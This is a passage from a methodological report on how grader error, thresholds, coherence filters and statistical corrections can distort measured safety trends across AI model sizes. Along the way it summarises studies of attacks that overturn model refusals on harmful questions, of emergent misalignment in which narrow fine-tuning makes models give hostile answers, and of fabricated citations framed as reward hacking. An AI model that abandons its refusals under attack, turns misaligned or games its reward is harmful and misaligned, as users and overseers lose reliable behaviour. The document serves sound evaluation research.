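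An automated attack then added text to each example to make the model choose the wrong label. The attack success rate is the share of the model's originally correct answers that became wrong after the attack. A program can count these errors without interpreting anything, as long as the added text does not change the right answer. The design of two tasks guaranteed this, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand for the other four.

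The effect of model size differed by task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam. Howe and colleagues concluded that size alone does not reliably make a model more robust. Uneven grading error cannot explain that result.

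Even without a grader, conclusions about size can depend on what a study measures. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to fool than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number. In both families, attacking larger models took more computing power, because each step requires running the model. Size can therefore look irrelevant for Qwen2.5 if a study counts attack steps, but protective if it measures computing power. The choice of measure also matters for defense, because larger models trained on examples of attacks needed fewer examples but more computing power than smaller ones to reach the same robustness.

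This design can't measure most of what people want to know about harmful answers. A classifier that mislabels spam does not help anyone commit a crime, and it can't refuse, give partial help or write a convincing but useless answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about how those behaviours change with model size.

The known answers are also less certain in some tasks than in others. Two of the six tasks used human preferences between chatbot answers as the correct labels. The smallest and largest models got 59% to 71% of these right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy for an attack to overturn. A less accurate model would have more lucky guesses, so it could look less robust than it is.

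Howe and colleagues used a grader in one experiment, in which they gave Qwen2.5 chat models harmful questions from StrongREJECT and GPT-4o judged whether the models answered. Larger models were consistently more robust to attack, which the researchers attribute to safety training. This is the part of the study most exposed to scoring error. The counting rule also matters, because the researchers counted only questions that a model had refused before the attack, about 56% of questions for the smallest model and 98% for the largest.

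If an attack overcame half of each model's refusals, both models would have an attack success rate of 50%. But the smallest model would answer 72% of all the harmful questions (the 44% it never refused plus half of the rest), compared with 51% for the largest. The attack success rate measures how well refusals withstand an attack, while the share of all questions answered measures how often a user would get an answer.

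### How a threshold can turn a gradual change into a jump

Many safety scores reduce each answer to yes or no. If an answer counts only when every part is right, steady improvement in the parts can look like a sudden change in the score.

Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, and an answer counts as a success only if all ten are correct. If the model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, the success rate is q to the power of 10. The table applies this formula to an invented model family in which q rises by 10 percentage points from each size to the next.

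| Model size | Steps correct on average | Answers with all ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3B | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10B | 70% | 2.8% |
| 30B | 80% | 10.7% |
| 100B | 90% | 34.9% |

A study that reported only the last column would find almost no danger up to 10 billion parameters and then a steep rise, whereas the middle column would show a steady rise from the start. With 70 questions per model, as in the small-model study, the first three models would probably have at most a few successes each, too few to show the increase among them.

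The jump may be real. If one wrong step makes the whole answer useless, the last column is the better measure of how many users would succeed. But that column does not show that the model's underlying ability changed suddenly, or that a family with a rate near zero is far from being dangerous.

This may help explain the copyright result in *HarmBench* described earlier, where success rose only in the largest models. Because that scorer checked for the protected text, a small model that reproduced only part of a passage might have scored zero. Measuring how much of the passage each answer contained would show whether the ability to reproduce it increased gradually with model size.

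Cutoffs on a rating scale cause a related problem. Suppose a grader accurately rates how harmful answers are from 1 to 5. A small model gets a 3 on 30% of its answers and a 5 on 2%, while a large model gets a 3 on 10% and a 5 on 8%. All their other answers get a 1. If ratings of 3 or more count as harmful, the rates are 32% and 18%, and the large model looks safer. If only a 5 counts, the rates are 2% and 8%, and the large model looks more dangerous.

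A cutoff matters less when few answers fall near it. One of the graders that Wan and colleagues tested rated answers from 0 to 10, and the harmful rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whichever cutoff they used, because most ratings were close to 0 or 10. All eight scoring methods labelled 928 of the 1,040 answers the same way. But the other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator had labelled harmful, so the measured rate depended largely on how each method scored the disputed answers.

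Some findings hold under any reasonable cutoff. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a training method reduced misaligned answers, defined as those GPT-4o rated below 30 out of 100. The researchers reapplied five cutoffs from 20 to 40 to more than 500,000 saved ratings, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in over 96% of runs. This required no new grading, so a study of model size could run the same check with almost no extra work.

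The maximum length of an answer can also act as a hidden threshold. HarmBench reports that changing how many tokens a model may write could change the success rate measured with a phrase list by up to 30%. A short limit can cut off a late refusal or the part of the answer that would have been harmful. Earlier studies used different limits, so comparing a small model from one paper with a large model from another is misleading.

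### How the coherence filter treats small models

Thresholds are especially important in research on emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Most studies use a method that Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which a grader rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, counts an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

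The coherence filter removes nonsense answers because a grader may rate them as poorly aligned, which could make a model damaged by training look malicious when it is only incoherent. But the filter also changes which answers the study measures. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, generated 1,200 answers from a model trained on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned, which they report as 5.9%. Those 54 are 4.5% of all 1,200 answers.

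The effect can be much larger if small models lose more coherence. In the invented example below, a large model and a small model each give 1,000 answers. All of the large model's answers are coherent, and 200 are misaligned. The small model gives 300 incoherent answers, and 100 of its 700 coherent answers are misaligned.

| Counting rule | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, and the grader rates all incoherent answers as misaligned | 40% | 20% |
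| Filter, as a share of coherent answers | 14% | 20% |
| Filter, as a share of all answers | 10% | 20% |

Without a filter, misalignment appears to fall with size, and with either filter it appears to rise. None of the three rules is neutral, because nobody knows how many of the small model's 300 incoherent answers would have been misaligned if it had written them clearly. If 60 would have been, the small model's rate would be 160 out of 1,000, or 16%, which is still below the large model's. If 200 would have been, the rate would be 30%, and misalignment would fall with size.

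Real models differ in how much coherence they lose. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. On average, the training reduced the share of coherent answers by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 12.9 points in Qwen3-32B. The researchers found no clear relation between size and susceptibility, but they warn that where coherence falls a lot, the remaining answers may be a skewed sample. The coherence filter removed more of Qwen3-8B's answers, so the comparison with Qwen3-32B is uncertain.

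They also adjusted each increase in bad behaviour for how much room there was for it to grow. If the rate before training is r and the rate after it is r′, the adjusted change is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.11, while a rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25. This scoring method makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can also create a size trend. If small models start with higher rates, the same 10-point rise will look larger in them.

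Studies also set the coherence filter at different levels. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) usually excluded answers with a coherence of 50 or less, but in one set of tests they raised the cutoff to 99 to keep only clearly coherent answers. They also excluded answers that the grader marked as refusals instead of rating for alignment. Both choices could be reasonable within one experiment, but they would remove more answers at some model sizes than at others if small models give incoherent answers more often or large models refuse more often.

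### Does emergent misalignment grow with size?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports the clearest size trend in this field. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code. The models then completed sentences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference in average rating between the two versions of each model. This difference correlated with size at 0.67 (p = 0.012), and at 0.90 when they used bad medical advice instead of code.

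Their method does not depend on a coherence filter. Subtracting the secure-code version's average rating removes any loss of coherence that both kinds of training cause equally, but not a loss specific to insecure code. Using averages also avoids a cutoff. However, they checked the grader only against another language model, on 100 completions, and found moderate agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63). They did not report agreement by model size.

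One of their conclusions depends on a threshold for statistical significance. They write that consistent emergent misalignment occurred only above 200 billion parameters, which suggests a minimum size. They called a model consistent if the difference was statistically significant in both of two training runs.

| Model | First run | Second run | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 1.53 | Partial |
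| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 | Consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 | Consistent |

The 70-billion-parameter model had a larger average effect than the 235-billion one, but it did not get the "consistent" label because the difference in its first run was not statistically significant. The data are much stronger evidence that the effect tends to grow with size than that there is a threshold at 200 billion parameters.

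Other studies disagree about the direction of the size effect. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, a 2025 study by Dickson found that larger models, in a range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, tended to be less misaligned, but the result was not significant (p = 0.07). They also cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues, in which training on medical data made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, compared with 0–9% of Qwen3-8B's. Domingues and colleagues tested the same two models and found the smaller one slightly more susceptible, with an average adjusted change of 0.24 compared with 0.20.

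The scorer is only one possible reason for this conflict. The studies also used different training data and test questions, and Domingues and colleagues averaged over eight kinds of behaviour. Using the same grader to rescore both Qwen models' saved answers, with and without a coherence filter, would show how much of the conflict comes from scoring.

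## How should a grader be checked across model sizes?

A grader has to be checked on each model separately because its error can differ between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) re-examined published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. An automatic grader scored about 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers scored 92% and 90% as safe, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38). The grader overstated harm by 4.5 points for o1 and 11.1 points for Claude.

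The same thing could happen between two sizes of one model family. Each step below catches a different error, and the steps are listed in the order researchers would take them.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Define harm in writing | People and grader apply different standards |
| Freeze the grader's version, instructions and cutoff | A change in scoring looks like a change in the models |
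| Label answers from every size, including those the grader passed as safe | Missed harm, and errors that occur at only one size |
| Hide model names from labellers and measure their agreement | Labellers' expectations, and unreliable labels |
| Report sensitivity and specificity for each model | Uneven error that an average hides |
| Compare answers of similar length | An effect of length looks like a difference in harm |
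| Rescore with a different kind of scorer | The trend depends on one scorer's quirks |

### Defining harm and freezing the grader

The definition comes first because people can't check a grader against a standard they don't share. Even a written definition can be read in more than one way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where several ratings of one item are reasonable. Researchers usually merge these ratings into a single "correct" label. Suppose a definition counts instructions for making a weapon as harmful, and a model gives instructions that would not work. Two careful labellers could disagree, and a majority vote would hide their disagreement. Researchers can add a rule for such cases, or they can let labellers mark an answer as open to either verdict and then compute the trend both ways.

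People checking a grader should label the same thing that the study counts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of a grader's individual decisions can be correct even when the software combines them incorrectly. Under the StrongREJECT formula, for example, an answer rated 3 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores exactly 0.5, which counts as harmless. One more point on either scale raises the score to 0.625, which counts as harmful. A grader could therefore get many verdicts wrong even if its ratings were nearly always within one point of people's.

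Researchers then freeze the grader's exact version, its instructions, the cutoff and the maximum answer length. They also need a rule for answers that the grader fails to score. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep to the norms of honest research, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no valid verdict on 979 of 21,600 answers (4.5%), while GPT-5.5 failed on 108. Yang and colleagues count such failures, and how the software handles them, as part of a grader's reliability.

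Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader returns no verdict on 50 answers, 40 of them harmful. If the study drops those 50, the measured rate will be 60 harmful answers out of 950, or 6.3% instead of 10%, even if the grader is right about all the others. If graders more often fail to return a verdict on the detailed harmful answers that large models write, harm will appear to fall with model size.

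### Choosing and labelling the answers

Labelling only the answers that the grader flagged reveals its false alarms but not its misses. The coin-flip audit described earlier had this gap. When harm is rare, a purely random sample contains too few harmful answers. Researchers can instead sample flagged and passed answers separately, as long as they weight the results afterwards.

In an invented example, a grader flags 200 of a model's 2,000 answers and passes 1,800. People label 100 of the flagged answers and find 60 harmful, then label 300 of the passed answers and find 3 harmful. At those rates, 120 of the 200 flagged answers and 18 of the 1,800 passed answers would be harmful.

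| | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60 / 63 = 95% | 120 / 138 = 87% |
| Specificity | 297 / 337 = 88% | 1,782 / 1,862 = 96% |

Some of the unweighted figures are too high and others too low, because the sample contains half of the flagged answers but only a sixth of the passed ones. The weighted sensitivity is still uncertain because it depends on just three harmful answers found among 300 passed ones. The true share of harmful answers among all passed answers could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%, which gives a sensitivity from about 70% to 97%.

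Labellers should see the answers from all sizes in one shuffled order, without model names or the grader's verdicts. If they labelled the small models' answers first and became stricter, the change in strictness would look like an effect of size. The grader shouldn't see the model names either. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, recommends hiding the experimental condition from the grader and checking the grader on a human-labelled sample drawn from every relevant group.

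Several people need to label each answer, because with one labeller, the labeller's mistakes can't be told apart from the grader's. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a single labeller finds them all but also calls 2% of the harmless answers harmful. That adds 19 false labels. A perfect grader would match only 50 of the 69 "harmful" labels, so its sensitivity would appear to be 72%. If three labellers made such mistakes independently, a majority vote would leave about one false label, and the apparent sensitivity would rise to 98%.

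*SciIntBench* includes a fairly thorough check of its two graders. Three people labelled 1,000 answers, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request, and the graders matched the majority label about 91% of the time. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between people and graders, so some of the errors on those requests probably reflect hard cases rather than faulty graders. A study of size could use the same design with 200 answers per model size. Lower agreement among people for one size is also worth reporting, because it makes the apparent error rates for that size less trustworthy.

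### Why one agreement figure is not enough

Many studies summarise a grader's accuracy with one number, the share of all human-labelled answers that it labels the same way. In the invented example below, each model gives 500 answers, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Small model | Large model | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers missed | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 200 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 10 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 50 of 800 |
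| Agreement with people | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 90% | 93.8% |
| True harmful rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Measured harmful rate | 14% | 26% | 20% |

The grader makes the large model look almost twice as dangerous as the small one, although both are equally safe. The pooled column hides this because the grader's measured rate there is exactly right. Reporting agreement for each model wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is 90% for both, so only the separate error rates show it.

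Raw agreement is also misleading when most answers are safe. If 5% of answers are harmful, a grader that calls everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models checked a grammar test in which the human majority judged 5.5% of the items faulty. The models agreed with that majority on 93.7–95.3% of items, while approving every item would have given 94.5% agreement. They found only 9–20% of the faulty items, and a single human judge found 47%.

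Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own share of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the grader that calls everything safe has 95% observed agreement and 95% chance agreement, so its kappa is 0. A second grader catches 25 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 25 harmless ones. It also agrees with people 95% of the time, but its chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so its kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47.

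In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a grader that sorted citations into real and fabricated matched hand-checked labels 96% of the time, passing the 90% threshold set in advance. But always answering "real" would have scored 88%. The published figures imply a sample of 50 citations, in which the grader caught four of the six fabrications. On a later sample with 73 fabrications, it caught 78% of them, and its weighted accuracy was only 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". The second test was much better evidence that the grader worked, even though its accuracy was lower.

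Kappa is a poor way to compare a grader's accuracy across model sizes, however, because it depends on how common harm is. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are harmful and 0.43 when 5% are. If larger models were safer, kappa would fall with size even if the grader were equally accurate at every size. In the table of two models above, kappa is 0.65 for the small model and 0.72 for the large one. These values don't show that the grader makes the large model look almost twice as dangerous as the small one.

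### How many answers to label

The number of labels determines how small a difference in error rates a study can detect. For two model sizes with n harmless answers each and a specificity near 0.90, the 95% margin of error on the difference in specificity is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n).

| Harmless answers labelled per size | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18.6 points |
| 100 | 8.3 points |
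| 400 | 4.2 points |
| 1,600 | 2.1 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. An undetected 8-point fall in specificity could create a false rise of more than 7 points in the measured harmful rate of a family whose true rate is 10%. Fitting a straight line through five evenly spaced sizes, with 100 harmless answers each, instead of comparing only the smallest and largest, reduces the margin on the end-to-end change only a little, from 8.3 to about 7.4 points.

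Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a new attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand. That is enough to expose a grader that fails badly, but spread over five model sizes it leaves only 20 answers per size, too few to show whether a 10-point trend is real.

Labelling is cheap compared with many experiments. Souly and colleagues paid about $1.84 per answer for five ratings. At that price, labelling 100 harmless answers at each of five sizes would cost about $920, and 400 at each size about $3,700. Using three ratings per answer would cut the larger sum to about $2,200. Labellers with expert knowledge of weapons or medicine would cost far more.

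Sensitivity is more expensive to measure because harmful answers are harder to find. With 100 harmful answers per size and a sensitivity near 0.80, the margin of error on the difference between two sizes is about 11 points. If only 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample would need 2,000 labels per size to contain 100 of them, which would cost about $18,000 for five sizes. Sampling more of the flagged answers lowers the cost, but, as in the weighted example, the few harmful answers found among those the grader passed still limit the precision. A small budget may only allow a good estimate of specificity and a rough one of sensitivity.

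### Length and a second scorer

If specificity differs between model sizes, grouping the answers by length can help explain why. Suppose a grader's specificity is 97% on short answers and 85% on long ones, whichever model wrote them. If 20% of the small model's harmless answers are long and 80% of the large model's are, overall specificity is 94.6% for the small model and 87.4% for the large one. The difference disappears when the models are compared within each length group, which suggests that length is the source of the error.

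Researchers can also cut all answers to the same length and score both the full and the shortened versions. A trend that appears only in the full versions needs a closer look, but it may be real. A long answer may be more harmful because it contains more usable detail, and the cut may remove that detail or a late refusal. People therefore also need to label some of the shortened answers, judging only the text that remains.

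The last check is to rescore all the answers with a second scorer and see whether the slope and the ranking of the models both hold. Both matter because one can hold without the other. Niloy and Rahaman's two scorers produced nearly the same correlation with size but different rankings of the models.

Beyer and colleagues ran this comparison on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models, using the HarmBench grader and the small trained StrongREJECT grader. HarmBench gave higher attack success rates, as expected from its looser definition of success. The gap between the graders varied by model, reaching 24 points, and differed clearly even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. If definition were the only difference and affected every model alike, the gap would be about the same for all of them. The variation is a warning sign, but it doesn't show which grader is wrong, or whether some models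 simply give more of the weak answers that only HarmBench counts as successes.

Because graders often share mistakes, the second scorer should work differently from the first, for example by using an expert's checklist or running the requested code.

### One regression for the models and the grader

A regression can test for uneven error and estimate the trend at the same time. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out such a method at the UK AI Security Institute. People and the grader score the same answers, and the regression treats each score as the sum of several influences. For yes-or-no verdicts on harm, it would be

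log-odds of a "harmful" verdict = baseline + model + grader + (grader × model).

If the probability of a "harmful" verdict is p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The model term measures how much more often one model's answers receive that verdict, and the grader term measures how much stricter the grader is than people overall. The last term, the interaction, measures how much the grader's extra strictness differs between models.

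In the two-model table above, for example, people judge 20% of each model's answers harmful, which is −1.39 in log-odds. The grader's rates are 14% for the small model (−1.82) and 26% for the large one (−1.05). The grader is 0.43 below people on the small model and 0.34 above them on the large one, so the interaction is 0.34 − (−0.43) = 0.77. If the grader were equally strict toward both models, the interaction would be zero.

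A clear interaction means the grader distorts the comparison, but not necessarily that its sensitivity or specificity has changed. In the earlier example, a scorer with the same error rates at every size turned true rates of 40% and 10% into measured rates of 48% and 27%, which raised the log-odds by 0.33 for the first model and 1.20 for the second. To test specificity alone, researchers can check whether the grader's verdicts vary by model on only the answers that people judged harmless. The same check on the answers judged harmful tests sensitivity.

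Including answer length in the regression can separate verbosity from harm. Longer answers may really be more harmful, so the regression needs one length effect for people and another for the grader. Suppose each extra 100 words raises the odds of a "harmful" verdict by 10% when people judge and by 30% when the grader does. The human effect reflects real harm, and the grader's length bias is the excess, which raises the odds by a factor of 1.3 / 1.1, or about 18%, per 100 words. If a large model writes 300 words more than a small one, this bias alone could turn a true harmful rate of 20% into a measured 29%. The method works only if the two models' answer lengths overlap, because otherwise the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of size.

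Dubois and colleagues also show that an agreement statistic alone isn't enough to determine why graders disagree. In one of their examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. When they removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness, which are much easier to deal with than random noise.

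*Skewed Score* uses only simulated data, so it demonstrates the method but does not show how large these biases are in practice. Even in the simulated data, the evidence that graders favoured models from their own family was inconclusive, because the uncertainty ranges partly overlapped. Like the simpler checks, a real study would need enough labels at each model size. The US standards agency NIST has applied a related kind of regression to 22 models on three benchmarks, but it did so to measure the models' accuracy, not to check graders.

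### Stress tests

Human labels show how often a grader is wrong, and artificial tests can help show why. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* is free software that generates such tests from a set of existing answers. Some tests rewrite an answer so that the correct verdict reverses. Others change its spacing, wording or length. The software also submits identical copies of an answer to check whether the grader is consistent. A person can accept, edit or reject each test.

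RAND's researchers tried it on four graders with only 10 to 16 answers per benchmark. On HarmBench answers, the graders averaged 50–62% on the three tests that changed only spacing or layout, and 72% on reworded answers. They averaged just 68% on identical copies, so much of the apparent sensitivity to layout may be ordinary inconsistency.

The results for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, again show that graders with the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81% accurate, but Claude missed 5 of 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm in 16 harmless cases, while Gemini missed 2 and raised 4. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 generated violations before using them, so a study shouldn't rely on automatically generated tests that nobody has read.

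The harness started mostly from answers by one model, GPT-4o-mini, so its results can't show whether a grader's error varies with model size. Running it on answers from models of each size would show, for example, whether a grader is less consistent on a small model's broken sentences.

### Official guidance and actual practice

Government guidance now calls for human validation, though not for every step above. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, support. It tells evaluators to check a grader against human judgments on a representative sample, use the same graders and criteria for all models, and keep records of the grader's output. Evaluators should also tune their procedure on different data from those used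 for the final results. For a grader, that means reporting accuracy only on labels that were not used to improve its instructions.

But the document mainly covers capability tests. It excludes refusal tests, red teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, which are the usual sources of safety trends. It also doesn't call for separate error rates for each model or specify how many answers people should label.

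The network built on a US draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's scope as automated benchmarks. NIST released the draft for public comment in January 2026 and presents its guidelines as voluntary. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* promotes the *Skewed Score* method for assessing a grader while answering a study's main question. Goh and colleagues, at Singapore's government technology agency, advise organisations that test chatbots to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against human annotations.

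Many researchers skip even the basic check of comparing a grader with human judgments. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the methods of papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 679 papers that used a language model as a grader, 254 (37%) compared it with human judgments. Another 179 had both kinds of score but reported no comparison, although about three quarters of these had model and human scores for at least one shared criterion. The counts are approximate because the extraction agreed with human readers on 89% of a sample about whether a paper had made the comparison.

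*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to validate the grader, and 21 used only one to four. Thirteen studies reported Cohen's kappa.

Neither count is specific to safety research or shows how many studies checked the grader separately for each model. Even a careful study can miss that check. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate users' needs, compared its grader with people on 258 ratings but had only about four items for each combination of model and test condition. It acknowledges that this is too few to estimate kappa for each model and claims only that the grader is good enough for comparing overall pass rates. Those comparisons still assume that the grader's errors are similar across models, which four items per combination can't establish.

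## Can a biased score be corrected afterwards?

Researchers who know a grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true harmful rate from the measured one. But if they estimate these values on one model's answers and apply them to another's, the correction can widen a false gap between the models or make the better one look clearly worse.

### Solving for the true rate

The measured rate p depends on the true rate θ through the formula given at the start:

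p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ.

Subtracting 1 − specificity from both sides and dividing by J gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate corrects a measured rate using the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set of answers that people have labelled. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for graders.

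In the first invented example of a false trend, a small and a large model each had a true harmful rate of 20%. The scorer's sensitivity was 0.90 for both, but its specificity was 0.95 on the small model and 0.75 on the large one, so the measured rates were 22% and 38%. The corrected rates depend on which specificity is used in the formula.

| Specificity used | Small model | Large model | Gap in points |
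|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22% | 38% | 16 |
| Each model's own | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Pooled value of 0.85 for both | 9% | 31% | 21 |
| Small model's 0.95 for both | 20% | 39% | 19 |
| Large model's 0.75 for both | −5% | 20% | 25 |

Correcting each model's score with that model's own specificity restores the true rates, but using any shared value widens the false gap. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the term 1 − specificity cancels out of the difference, so the corrected gap is the measured gap divided by J. With the pooled value, that is 16 / 0.75, or about 21 points. Dividing by J is right when the true error rates are equal, because equal error shrinks a real gap by the factor J, but it enlarges a false gap created by unequal error rates.

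The researcher can at least tell from the negative rate in the last row that something is wrong. The pooled correction gives 9% and 31%, which are both believable, so neither shows that anything is wrong.

### Why the corrected rate is less certain

Dividing by J also magnifies chance error. If J is 0.5, an error of 2 points in the measured rate becomes an error of 4 points in the corrected one. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows as 1/J². Lee and colleagues give the full formula:

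variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of answers that only the grader scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. The first term reflects random variation in the model's answers, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the grader's error rates. Researchers can easily shrink the first term by grading more answers, but only more human labels will shrink the other two. If J fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and the numerator stayed the same, the variance would be 16 times as large and the margin of error four times as wide.

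Suppose that, in the example above, people label 125 random answers from each model and find 25 harmful and 100 harmless, and the grader scores another 1,000 answers from each. The large model's corrected rate is then 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. Its measured rate of 38% had a margin of only 3 points, so it looks far more precise than the corrected rate even though it is wrong.

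### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference takes the opposite route. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader's scores to adjust them. The version called PPI++ estimates the true rate as

human rate on labelled answers + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled answers − grader's rate on labelled answers).

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the grader's scores move the estimate. Suppose people label 125 of the large model's answers and find 20 harmful (16%). The grader flags 44 of the same answers (35.2%) but 38% of the 1,000 unlabelled ones. The 2.8-point difference suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too few harmful answers. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate rises by 0.4 × 2.8 points, from 16% to about 17.1%.

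The grader's false alarms largely cancel here because they occur in both samples. The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but both samples must come from the same model. If humans labeled a small model's responses, the estimate would start from that model's harmful rate, which doesn't measure a large model's rate.

Researchers can choose λ to minimise the variance. With many unlabelled answers, the best value is about

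λ = J × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to depend only on the human labels. With a useless grader, the Rogan–Gladen formula would instead divide by a number close to zero. The table compares the approximate 95% margins for the two invented models, each with 125 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers.

| Method | Small model (J = 0.85) | Large model (J = 0.65) | Gap between them |
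|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7.0 points | ±7.0 points | ±9.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | ±5.7 | ±12.0 | ±13.3 |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 | ±6.1 | ±7.5 |

For the large model, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the 125 human labels it relies on, so a researcher would do better to ignore the grader and use those labels alone. PPI++ improves on the human labels for both models, but only slightly where the grader is poor.

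Chen and colleagues proved that even the original version of prediction-powered inference, which fixes λ at 1, has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on real human preferences between chatbot answers, with a tenth of the answers labelled. The 90% intervals for PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points wide. Those for Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points, which at the upper end covers almost every possible value.

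### A correction that reversed the result

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these corrections on questions with known answers. Two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest the test set.

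Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the biology test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. The table shows estimates of that difference, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative estimate makes Qwen look better.

| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
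| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++ with twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw scores gave a value with the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The corrected interval excluded every positive value, including the true one. This version imitates a common situation in which a developer has labels for an existing model and wants to compare a new model with it without paying for more labels.

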